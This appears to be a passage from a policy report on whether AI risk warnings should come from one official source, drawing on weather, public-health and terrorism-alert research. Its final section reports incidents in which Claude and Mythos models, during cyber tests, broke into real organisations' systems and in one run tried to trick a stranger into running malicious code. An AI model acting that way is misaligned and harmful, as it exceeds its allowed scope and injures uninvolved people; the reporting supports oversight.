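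Few people relied mainly on the milder warning, although the party's host had good reason to prefer it. This counts against another expectation of those who advocate a single source, that people will believe whichever warning suits them. Among those who saw two amounts of rain on the same scale, 29.7% relied mainly on the severe warning and 8.3% on the mild one, while the rest used both. The order of the warnings probably explains a little of the gap, because even with nearly identical warnings 13% relied on the first and 7.7% on the second.

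When asked what they would like to receive, 43.8% of people wanted a single harmonised warning from the national authorities. Another 19.1% were happy with several warnings that looked different, 12% accepted several that differed in content, and 25.2% had no preference. Almost two-thirds of the people who regularly looked for weather information consulted more than one provider.

Weyrich and his colleagues recommended that Swiss forecasters agree on common warning levels, thresholds and colours. MeteoSwiss would remain the official authority, and private companies would continue to issue warnings based on their own data and models.

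### Snow forecasts and school closures

*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021) gave a more favourable picture of disagreement. The researchers asked 349 psychology students at the University of Washington to advise schools on whether to close because of snow. In each of 24 rounds, a student saw one forecast for the next day from each of two invented companies. The rule was to close if six inches or more seemed likely.

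The students had a budget of points. They lost two points for closing a school, because pupils would have to make up the day. They lost nothing for leaving it open unless at least six inches of snow fell, in which case they lost six points for the risk of accidents. Anyone who finished with more than 72 points received cash for the surplus, and about 30% did. After every decision the students learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in each forecast from 1 to 6.

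The students' trust depended far more on whether a forecast had been right than on whether the two forecasts had agreed. Average trust was 3.51 after an accurate forecast and 2.40 after an inaccurate one. Disagreement had no significant overall effect once the students knew the outcome. Trust after an inaccurate forecast was slightly higher if the other company had disagreed with it (2.49 against 2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that disagreement had already led the students to expect an uncertain outcome, so the error seemed less bad.

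Before they knew the outcome, the students trusted conflicting forecasts a little less than matching ones (2.95 against 3.11) and had less confidence in their own decisions (2.93 against 3.27). Su and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on financial advice by the psychologist David Budescu and others. People who received conflicting expert opinions tended to average them, and felt less sure of the result than people whose experts agreed.

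The students also averaged the forecasts, leaning slightly towards the higher one. When the forecasts disagreed, the range of snowfall that would not have surprised them widened from 2.7 to 3.2 inches. They advised closing in 63% of the rounds with conflicting forecasts and 57% of the rounds with matching ones.

The extra caution was sensible under the rules of the game. At least six inches fell in half the rounds, so people lost two points by closing a school and an average of three by leaving it open. Caution would have been a mistake if they had lost four points by closing, and the experiment can't show whether they would then have reacted to disagreement differently.

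### When one source changes its mind

Even a single official source can send conflicting messages, because its forecasts change as new evidence arrives. Like the US National Hurricane Center, it must choose between correcting its forecasts promptly and appearing consistent.

In October 2016, forecasters warned three days ahead of destructive winds in western Washington State. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was only windy, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn use this case to warn against keeping a forecast unchanged to protect the public's trust.

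They tested this in three experiments with a total of 683 students, using the same school-closing game. This time a single company forecast Wednesday's snow on Monday and again on Tuesday. Changing the forecast reduced trust, but in every experiment getting it wrong reduced trust more. In the first experiment, inaccuracy reduced trust by 0.79 standard deviations and inconsistency by 0.24. In the third, which had the fairest comparison, the reductions were 0.79 and 0.61.

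In two of three experiments, students trusted a forecaster more when Tuesday's forecast corrected Monday's than when it repeated Monday's error. Average trust was 3.25 against 2.96 in the first experiment and 3.29 against 3.10 in the second. In the third, the difference was only 0.10, which could have been chance. The students also seemed to understand that Tuesday's forecast replaced Monday's. In the first experiment, their own estimates rose by 0.83 inches for each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast and by 0.11 inches for each extra inch in Monday's.

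These forecasts were artificial, and half were wrong by design. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) then used real forecasts from historical records and had 398 students make 130 decisions each. This time, larger changes between the two forecasts slightly increased trust. Burgeno and Joslyn treat this result cautiously, because most of the changes were towards more snow, which usually fell. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch line, so a change seldom turned the advice from "stay open" to "close". Errors still reduced trust, as in the earlier experiments.

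Half the students in the 2023 experiment also saw the probability of six inches or more. They trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. Disagreement between the forecasts had made students close schools more often in general, whereas a stated probability made them close more often when closing was worth the cost and less often when it wasn't. This gives advocates of one official source a good reply to people who value disagreement for revealing uncertainty. A single source can state its own uncertainty as a number, which people can use more precisely than disagreement, but the reply works only if the source is willing to publish that uncertainty.

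### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Conflicting messages made the Swiss respondents less likely to protect themselves but made the American students more likely to do so. The two studies compared those messages with different baselines, which explains much of the contradiction.

In the Swiss survey, the matching pair consisted of two very severe warnings, so any change in content could only make the pair milder. In the American game, half of the matching pairs predicted heavy snow and half predicted light snow, while each conflicting pair had one forecast on each side of the six-inch line. Students who expected at least six inches closed the school about 90% of the time, and those who expected less closed it about 28% of the time. The 63% rate for conflicting forecasts lies between the two. Disagreement therefore made students more cautious than two light-snow forecasts did, and probably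 less cautious than two heavy-snow forecasts did, as in Switzerland.

One of the 2020 experiments supports this reading. When the latest forecast was four inches, below the line for closing, students closed the school 9% of the time if the previous forecast had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. When the latest forecast was seven inches, they closed it 95% of the time if the previous forecast had been the same and 91% if it had been different.

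When people receive conflicting messages, their response seems to fall between those that each message would produce alone. Fewer people will protect themselves if somebody plays down an authority's correct warning, and more will if an outsider raises the alarm when the authority has wrongly reassured them. In Galveston in 1900, the authority wrongly reassured people, and a conflicting message from Havana might have helped. An exclusive right to warn prevents both effects, so its value depends on how often the authority is right when others contradict it.

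The experiments also differed in their stakes. The students saw the results of their decisions and could win money, while the Swiss respondents only said what they would do. People don't always act as they say they will. In another of Weyrich's online surveys, warnings that described a storm's likely impact made people more likely to say they would protect themselves. When he tested such warnings in real windy weather, through the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm, describing the impact made no difference. People responded to how severe the wind was and how soon it would arrive. In a real storm, the effect of conflicting warnings might also vanish, or it might be much larger than in the Swiss survey.

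The American forecasts all used the same format, so those experiments did not test the effect of clashing colours and scales. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) still accept that consistent terminology and formats help people find and understand information. A common format is the only reform that both groups of researchers support.

Neither group tested sources whose interests conflict. Weyrich's respondents didn't know who had issued the warnings, and the companies presented to the American students were invented. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer sells the product and the model's critics may be known for opposing it, so people will judge the sources as well as what they say. Participants in these experiments also received at most two messages about the same event, whereas a striking AI finding can set off dozens of public reactions within a day.

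AI also differs from snow in how quickly people learn who was right. The students' doubts about conflicting forecasts mostly disappeared once they saw the snow. If one laboratory warns that a model could help an amateur make a weapon and another disagrees, people may never find out who was right. A year without an attack might mean that the warning was wrong, that it led the developer to fix the problem, or that nobody tried. People who hear such a dispute may keep the doubts the students had before the snow fell, trusting the sources less and feeling less confident in their own decisions. Conflicting warnings about a dangerous capability may therefore do more lasting harm than conflicting weather forecasts. Software flaws are more like weather, because experts can usually test whether an attack works.

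### Conflicting advice in real emergencies

Evidence from real emergencies is harder to interpret because nobody can rerun a disaster with different warnings, but it involves people with something to lose.

Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans first called for a voluntary evacuation and made it mandatory only on the day before the storm arrived. Elder and colleagues (2007) studied the decisions of African American residents who stayed. According to the summary in Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), inconsistent evacuation orders made the hurricane seem less serious and contributed to the decision to stay. The study was qualitative, so it shows the reasons people gave but not how many would have left under consistent orders. Many residents also had no car and little money.

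Burgeno and Joslyn point out that these were conflicting instructions, while their own students saw conflicting forecasts, and they suspect that people may tolerate conflicting advice less well. This seems plausible, because someone who hears forecasts of five and seven inches can prepare for six, while someone told both to leave and to stay has no such middle option.

Advice about masks in the COVID-19 pandemic conflicted over time and between authorities. In February 2020 American health officials urged the public not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospitals. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended face coverings for the general public. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not give similar advice until June. In the meantime, scientists had learned more about how people without symptoms spread the virus. But the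 early advice had mixed a judgement about whether masks worked with a wish to protect the supply, so the later change looked like more of a reversal than it was. It is hard to say how much the conflicting advice reduced mask-wearing, because supply, politics and fear of the disease were changing too.

Even if each country had one official source, those sources could disagree. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto if they could, the CDC only urged caution, and the Canadian government thought both warnings unnecessary, as Sandman (2006) recounts in *Speak with One Voice*. Toronto later discovered that a second wave of cases had been developing at the time. If a rule had required the three authorities to agree, they might well have settled on something milder than WHO's advice, and WHO could not have given the warning that events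 best supported. The same problem would arise with AI, because people all over the world use the same models and one country's exclusive right to issue warnings does not bind its neighbours.

The anthrax attacks of 2001, in which someone posted letters containing deadly spores, are a more useful comparison, because some American officials explained their differences and others did not. Health authorities in Florida and Washington took nasal swabs from hundreds of people who might have been exposed. The swabs helped them trace where the spores had spread, but could not reliably show whether a person was infected. New Jersey's officials sensibly took fewer. They did not explain why, partly because they didn't want to criticise the other authorities, and many postal workers were angry that the state was denying them "the test for anthrax".

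Georges Benjamin, the head of Maryland's health department, disagreed with the federal advice on how long people with only slight exposure should take antibiotics, so he gave different advice and told the public why. In 2003 he thought it had been acceptable to disagree on a narrow medical question as long as everyone understood the reasons. Yet in testimony to Congress that year he called for "a single, consistent voice". He may have thought that disagreeing again would be risky, even though it had worked.

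For *Speaking with One Voice*, Clarke, Chess and colleagues (2006) interviewed local officials in New Jersey about the anthrax attacks. They concluded that speaking with one voice may be wise but should not be taken for granted, since different audiences may need different messages. Postal workers wanted to know whether to take a pill, and hospital staff wanted to know which patients to test. The two groups could receive different messages that agreed on the facts.

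### Sandman's case against one voice

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, helped write the CDC's handbook on emergency communication but could not persuade its editors to remove the advice to "speak with one voice". In 2006 he set out his objections at length. He was writing mainly about organisations whose own experts disagree, but he extended the argument to groups of agencies.

Sandman worries mainly about who gets silenced, because in his experience the people who ask for unity are usually on the reassuring side of an internal argument and want to quieten their worried colleagues. Those colleagues are sometimes right, and silencing them leaves the public unprepared. An agency that hides its disagreements also appears more certain than it is, and people who find out later feel misled. Sandman thinks people usually become more careful when they hear that experts disagree, which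 he considers sound. He admits that they sometimes overreact for a while, but knows of no case in which expert disagreement caused a panic.

Sandman also doubts that speaking with one voice is possible. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company told its staff to send all questions to the public affairs office. Reporters copied licence plates in the company's car park, traced the owners and telephoned them at home. Many employees talked, and much of what they said was wrong because the company hadn't briefed people who weren't supposed to speak. The company's secrecy led to worse conflicts between messages than openness would have.

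Sandman prefers to publish a range of estimates. When the US government planned to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, the CDC considered asking experts to agree on one estimate of how often the vaccine caused serious side effects. Sandman advised against it, because a single figure would almost certainly prove wrong and reporters would find the experts' earlier estimates. The CDC took his advice.

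Sandman defends some public disagreement, but he thinks it damages confidence when the sources seem unaware of each other, treat each other with contempt, or contradict each other about what they have decided. If one health department tells people to boil water for five minutes and another says seven, he would have them telephone each other and agree on "five to seven". His ideal, which takes a good deal of coordination, is two agencies that keep in touch, say openly that they made different choices, and explain each other's reasons.

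Weyrich replies that Sandman offers no empirical research, and that the Swiss respondents became less likely to act when warnings conflicted. He is right about the research, since Sandman relies on cases he has chosen from a long career. The Swiss finding is weaker evidence, because the conflicting warnings often contained milder news, which may explain why people were less likely to act. Weyrich also accepts that Sandman may be partly right, since conflicting content seemed to do less harm than conflicting colours, perhaps because people recognise real uncertainty. The American results fit Sandman's view better, although those students had time to think and faced no danger.

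A more serious difficulty for Sandman is that some warnings leave little time to act. Most of his examples involve decisions people could make over days, such as whether to travel or how long to take a medicine. A family with ten minutes before a tornado has no use for a fair account of a debate among forecasters. A hospital IT manager whose software is under attack tonight also needs an instruction, such as which machines to disconnect, and can read about the disagreement later.

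The other difficulty is that people can manufacture disagreement. If the public treats a split among experts as a sign of uncertainty, anyone who profits from delay has a reason to create one. Tobacco companies did this for decades by paying for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Sandman's answer for smoking is that health agencies should speak with one voice when only one opinion is legitimate. But someone has to decide when that point has been reached, and experts may not have had time to reach it with a new AI model. A developer that disputes a warning about its own product may be protecting its sales or may know more than its critics, and the public often won't be able to tell which.

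People learn even less from a conflict when only one side gives its reasons, as in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

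## False alarms, missed events and who sets the threshold

Two sources with the same evidence can still disagree about whether to warn, because each sets its own warning threshold. People who favour a single official source for AI warnings often argue that a public body will choose this threshold better than competing providers, since it has nothing to sell. Testing that claim requires a way to count errors and some idea of how much harm each one does.

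### Counting errors

Besides false alarms and misses, a source can be right in two ways, by warning of a real threat (a hit) or by staying silent about a harmless one. Forecasters summarise the results in three ratios:

- The hit rate is the share of real threats that the source warned about.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it warned anyway.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that turned out to be false.

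When real threats are rare, a source with a low false-positive rate can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a source examines 1,000 harmless cases and one real threat, and flags the threat and ten of the harmless cases. Its false-positive rate is 1%, but ten of its eleven warnings were wrong, so its false alarm ratio is 91%.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that American forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and that about 75% of their tornado warnings are false alarms. Nobody can calculate the forecasters' false-positive rate, because nobody can count the times they were right not to warn. These figures also depend on the scoring rules, as they did in the quarrel over FitzRoy's storm warnings. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm if the tornado appeared in a different place or at a different time, or if officials could not confirm a tornado.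 Warnings about what an AI model can do will be harder still to score, because people may never find out who was right.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A false alarm ratio of 75% sounds terrible, but whether it matters depends on what people lose by acting and by not acting. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning and L the loss that acting would avoid if the threat is real. If the probability of a real threat is p, acting saves p × L on average and costs C. It is therefore worth acting when p × L is greater than C, or

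p > C / L

According to the cost–loss rule, a family under a tornado warning with a one in four chance of being right should shelter if the harm avoided in a tornado is more than four times as bad as spending a few minutes in the basement, which it obviously is.

The same warning can justify action for one recipient and not for another. For example, a hospital and a bakery might each lose $1,000 by disconnecting their computers for a night. A successful attack would cost the hospital $100,000 and the bakery $10,000. The hospital should disconnect if the chance of an attack is above 1%, but the bakery only if it is above 10%, so no single threshold suits them both.

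### What a second source adds

Suppose that over several years there are 1,000 suspected threats, of which 50 are real. An official source catches 70% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. A private source catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the private source is as likely to catch a threat the official source missed as one it caught. The table shows the average results of four ways of using the two sources, and the net saving for the hospital and the bakery if each would be a victim of all 50 real threats.

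| Act when | Hits | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Hospital saves | Bakery saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources warn | 31.5 | 9.5 | 23% | $3.11 million | $274,000 |
| The official source warns | 35 | 47.5 | 58% | $3.42 million | $267,500 |
| The private source warns | 45 | 190 | 81% | $4.27 million | $215,000 |
| Either source warns | 48.5 | 228 | 82% | $4.57 million | $208,500 |

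The saving is the number of hits multiplied by L, minus C for every warning acted on. The hospital saves most by acting on any warning, and the bakery by waiting until both sources agree. Relying on the private source alone is never best. The best rule is "both" when L is between about 1.3 and 11.9 times C, "official" between 11.9 and 14.4 times, and "either" between 14.4 and about 480 times. Above that, it is best to act on every suspected threat without waiting for a warning.

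These boundaries follow from the cost–loss rule. The threat is real 77% of the time when both sources warn, 8.4% when only the official source warns, and 7.0% when only the private one does. The hospital's 1% threshold is below all three figures, while the bakery's 10% threshold is below only the first.

The range in which someone should listen to the official source and ignore the private one is therefore very narrow. But if the law silenced the private source, the hospital would lose $1.16 million and the bakery only $6,500. The bakery might even be better off, because if its owner cannot tell the two sources apart and acts on every warning, she saves $59,000 less than if she heard only the official one. An exclusive source protects people who would otherwise respond to everything, but it harms those with the most to lose from a missed event.

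The two sources are about equally skilled at spotting threats, and the private one has a higher hit rate because it warns on weaker evidence. In the standard model of detection, each case produces evidence of some strength, and the strengths for real and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. On that model, the official source could also catch 90% of real threats by warning on weaker evidence, but it would then wrongly flag about 19% of harmless cases.

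That matters if both sources rely on the same data, such as a developer's safety report. In the extreme case they see the same evidence, so the private source warns of everything the official one does and more. Acting when both warn is then the same as following the official source, and acting when either warns is the same as following the private one. The number of real threats that both miss rises from 1.5 to 5. The bakery gains nothing from the private source. The hospital still gains about $850,000, but the official source could provide that benefit by lowering its threshold.

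Most real pairs of sources fall between these cases. An evaluator that runs its own tests on an AI model can catch what the developer overlooked, while a newsletter that rereads the developer's system card mostly adds a different opinion about how much evidence is enough to justify a warning.

### Who pays for a false alarm

The Swiss weather providers show how a source's warning threshold depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Weyrich explains that a warning from MeteoSwiss can lead the police, fire brigades, army and civil defence to deploy at considerable expense, so the agency has an internal policy of keeping its false alarm ratio below a certain limit. Private companies have no such obligation and their warnings have no such consequences, so they can aim for a higher hit rate and accept more false alarms.

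People involved in Swiss warnings have long suspected that private companies use this freedom to warn more often and more severely. Weyrich followed the four main providers between August and November 2017 and found that in most cases at least one private provider had issued a more severe warning than MeteoSwiss, though the study was not designed to settle the question. The providers' thresholds for wind in the lowlands are more mixed. The table shows the wind speed, in kilometres an hour, at which each provider moved to its next warning level.

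| Provider | Lowest warning | Next | Next | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeteoSwiss (national service) | 70 | 90 | 110 | 140 |
| SRF Meteo (public broadcaster) | 60 | 75 | – | 100 |
| Meteonews (company) | 65 | 90 | – | 120 |
| Meteocentrale (company) | 75 | 100 | – | 130 |

Every other provider reached its highest level before MeteoSwiss did. Meteocentrale, a private company, started warning later than MeteoSwiss, except in the mountains, where it issued an orange warning at 100 kilometres an hour and MeteoSwiss waited for 130. The public broadcaster, SRF Meteo, warned most readily. It isn't responsible for sending out the fire brigade, but it has no shareholders either, so private ownership alone doesn't explain these choices.

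MeteoSwiss also issued an early notice, up to five days ahead, when it judged severe wind at least 40% likely. Under the cost–loss rule, a 40% threshold suits someone whose loss would be two and a half times the cost of preparing. That threshold may be about right for an authority deciding whether to put crews on standby. A campsite owner who could take down her tents for a tenth of what they are worth would want a notice at 10%.

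### What sources of AI warnings have to gain

The same reasoning suggests how sources of AI warnings will behave. A developer pays much of the cost of acting on a warning about its own model, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost the company $50 million and nobody else anything, and a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company expects to bear $100 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would then withdraw the model only if it put the chance of disaster above 50%. If it had to bear all the damage, the threshold would be 5%, so even an honest company can warn far too late by this measure.

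But developers also have reasons to sound alarmed. A warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises how capable it is, and may encourage governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A developer will probably speak more freely about the power of its technology than about a particular defect in a product already on sale. Anthropic lost customers and gained a great deal of attention when it limited access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell which consideration mattered more.

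Evaluators have the advantage of losing nothing when a model sells badly. However, a group such as METR needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, so it may hesitate to publish an uncertain finding that would annoy them. Donors and journalists give more attention to an evaluator that finds something. These pressures work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

**Security vendors** sell protection, and their customers pay for repairs and lost working hours after a warning. A vendor will therefore tend to warn on weak evidence, like the private source in the example. The main restraint is that a customer who receives hundreds of false alarms can cancel the contract. When the flaw is in the vendor's own software, the vendor's incentives are more like a developer's.

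Public agencies don't sell AI models or profit from fear of them, but their officials get blamed for mistakes. An inquiry may name them after a missed attack, while the harm from a false alarm is often spread over thousands of organisations that each lose a morning's work. This encourages officials to warn too much. They are encouraged to warn too little when a false alarm would hurt a few powerful companies that can call a minister the same day, as a false alarm about one company's AI model would.

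An agency can also protect itself by choosing a task it can hardly get wrong. CISA's catalogue lists only software flaws that attackers already exploit, so it should produce very few false alarms. However, it lists each flaw too late to warn the first victims.

A public body has less reason than a developer or a security vendor to distort its threshold, as advocates of a single source believe. But where it sets the threshold still depends on which errors its superiors punish. For example, Lim and colleagues report that the US National Weather Service's false alarm ratio for tornadoes has fallen since 2012 because the service put more emphasis on reducing false alarms, but its hit rate and the time between warning and tornado have fallen too.

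### Does crying wolf matter?

The cost–loss rule treats each warning separately. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, it does more harm than the rule accounts for, and a source should wait for stronger evidence before it warns. Advocates of a single source could then argue that rival providers damage the public trust they all rely on. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf" effect for decades, with inconsistent results.

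The most worrying evidence comes from tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for tornado strength and other factors. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. People in areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the data don't capture, but the effect held up when Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

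They also estimated that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm, and concluded that the Weather Service could not have saved lives by raising or lowering its threshold for tornado warnings. This is some of the best evidence that a public body can set a sensible threshold. But the Weather Service finds out within the hour whether a tornado came, and has had thousands of chances to learn.

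Survey results conflict on whether people notice how often warnings are wrong. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people's opinions about the accuracy of their local tornado warnings partly reflected the warnings they had received. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Trainor et al. (2015) found no relation between people's beliefs about how often warnings were false and the actual false alarm ratio in their county, yet people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

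Lim and colleagues confirmed only part of this in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. Like Trainor et al., they found no link between people's beliefs about false alarms and the real false alarm ratio. The average respondent thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the real figure was about 87%. People who thought the alerts accurate were more likely to have taken protective action, which fits what Ripberger and colleagues found. But the real ratio didn't predict who had acted. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. After a false alarm, 58% expected to listen more to future warnings, and respondents mostly reported feeling relieved. These results are reassuring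 but not very strong. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the differences between counties may have been too small to show an effect.

*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 people in the flood-prone Kyushu region of Japan and found, like the American work, that beliefs about false alarms have little to do with the real false alarm ratio. But in Kyushu, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

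Newer field experiments avoid some of these problems by measuring what people do. For *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) worked with a service that phoned rainfall forecasts to more than 27,000 coffee farmers in Karnataka, India. Since forecast errors fell more or less at random, the researchers could compare farmers whose last forecast had been wrong with those whose last forecast had been right. After a false alarm, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next call. The drop was larger among farmers without working irrigation, who had more to lose from the weather, and 36% smaller among farmers whose first forecasts had been accurate.

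Missing a telephone call is less serious than missing an evacuation, but early accuracy still matters for any new source of AI warnings. If its first two or three warnings are wrong, people may be reluctant to listen to the fourth.

In *Check or reject?* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025), people in Germany used a fire-warning app for two weeks. False alarms reduced their trust in the app and their intention to keep using it. A resident of Carnation, Washington, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that the sound would still frighten her, but she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

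None of this means that a source should try to eliminate false alarms. In a laboratory game described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. They faced a heavy penalty if they failed to salt before a freeze. Players made worse decisions when the advice produced very many false alarms, and also when it produced very few. A likely reason for the second result is that advice with very few false alarms also misses some freezes. Lowering the false alarm rate a little did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they did.

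Telling players the probability of freezing improved both. Someone who knows the probability can apply the cost–loss rule to their own costs, so the hospital and the bakery can use the same warning. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which adding probabilities to tornado warnings improved people's understanding and trust compared with the current type, an outline on a map, although colour-coding the probabilities caused misunderstandings. Probabilities don't remove the cry wolf effect entirely, since the Indian farmers who heard them were also less likely to answer the phone after a false alarm.

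For AI, the main difficulty is that few people could justify a published probability. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about three in ten of the days when they forecast a 30% chance. Nobody has a comparable record for attacks with AI-designed weapons, so a published figure of 5% would be a guess. Security researchers can do better with software flaws, because attackers exploit enough of them every year to test a prediction.

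### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The United States has already run an official warning service for terrorism, a rare and deliberate danger for which most of the evidence was secret. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the White House announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, with five levels of risk from green for "low" to red for "severe". The directive that created it did not define what made a risk high or severe.

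From 2002 to mid-2007, the national terrorism alert level never dropped below yellow, and officials raised it to orange, the second-highest level, eight times, according to *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007). None of the eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. That does not prove that the threshold was too low. If an attack would do a thousand times as much harm as an alert, an alert is worthwhile at a probability of one in a thousand, and nearly all such alerts will be false alarms. An alert may also have deterred an attacker. As Shapiro and Cohen observe, people can see whether a storm arrived, but a successful terrorism alert may be followed by nothing, so the public can't tell whether it was accurate. Warnings about AI capabilities have the same problem.

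Federal officials set the alert level but did not pay for most of the response. Cities and states had to pay for extra policing, and only those receiving certain federal grants could reclaim part of the cost. The federal government could not order them to act, so an alert worked only if they believed it. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but took no similar measures for later ones. In polls in 2003 and early 2004, most people said the alerts were useful, but only 9% said they had changed their daily routine because of them.

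One problem was that the alerts contained so little information. Federal agencies and states generally told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that they had received no specific information or guidance when the level rose to orange (*Homeland Security*, 2004). A May 2003 notice to businesses suggested that companies consider installing caller ID and listed possible targets from nuclear plants and dams to petrol stations and railways, too broad a range for a police chief to work out what to guard.

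People also began to suspect that politics influenced the alert level. An official body may have political motives for a warning even if it has no commercial ones. In February 2003 the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, during the presidential campaign, 40% of Americans believed that increases were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 3% after increases, though this doesn't show that anyone raised the level for that reason. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later recalled that other officials had sometimes pressed hard for an increase that his department thought unjustified.

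From August 2004 the department tried to improve its alerts by directing them at particular places and industries, such as banks in New York, and suggesting what they should do. But in July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for public transport even though the new secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later it lowered the level because there was no specific threat.

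In 2009 an official task force reviewed the alerts. CBS News reported that public commenters compared them to the boy who cried wolf. The task force found that the alerts had worked reasonably well for police and emergency services, which had learned what was expected of them, but had communicated poorly with everyone else. The alert level was easy to raise, but there was no proper procedure for lowering it. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force wanted written criteria for raising the level, narrower alerts that included advice, and an explanation to the public after each alert.

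Nothing changed for another year and a half. By April 2011 the level had been orange for aviation and yellow for everything else for nearly five years, and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano told reporters that the system had lost its usefulness "except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011). Its replacement had only two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" above that. In *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), the White House promised to tell the public whatever it could about how to protect themselves. Each alert would expire after two weeks unless the department renewed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter*.

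An expiry date on a warning makes officials decide again, on current evidence, whether the danger still meets their threshold. AI warnings need expiry dates more than storm warnings do, because anyone can see that a storm has passed, but a hospital that has disconnected AI software can't see whether the developer has fixed it.

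## Whether a public body can know enough and speak freely

An official deciding whether to let an AI warning expire needs to know whether the developer has fixed the fault, and often only the developer can tell her. Advocates of a single official source assume that a public body can obtain such information and will speak when it should.

### What the developers hold

Weather services rarely have to ask for data because governments own most of the important instruments, whereas in AI the companies own them. Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that a handful of firms have most of the technical expertise and that private owners hold almost 94% of American computing capacity. They also cite a forecast that four companies would invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. CAISI had $10 million that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National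 Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo proposing a much larger institute.

The comparison overstates the gap, because testing a model takes far less computing than building one. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate the most capable models. One cluster owned by the company xAI had 200,000. A government could easily afford the chips, but it would still need a developer's permission to run its model and read its records.

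Those records matter because an AI model can do damage that nobody notices at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was working in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a batch. Staff noticed this in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

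No regulator could have discovered the January break-in without those logs, and the company, which had them, overlooked the break-in for about seven months. The case is a good argument for giving outsiders a right to ask for records, because METR's request helped before METR had read anything.

### What the government institutes can test

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute works on similar terms, which grew out of promises that companies made at the 2023 summit. The British institute's initial £100 million was start-up funding, not a yearly budget, but it still indicates how differently the two governments valued the work. The Federation of American Scientists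 memo, written in about mid-2025, called for CAISI to have at least $67 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff.

A well-funded institute can learn things that a developer has not. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards it builds into its general-release models, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as it then did for all such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, the model tried to trick a stranger into running malicious code, an attempt that probably fell outside California's reporting rules.

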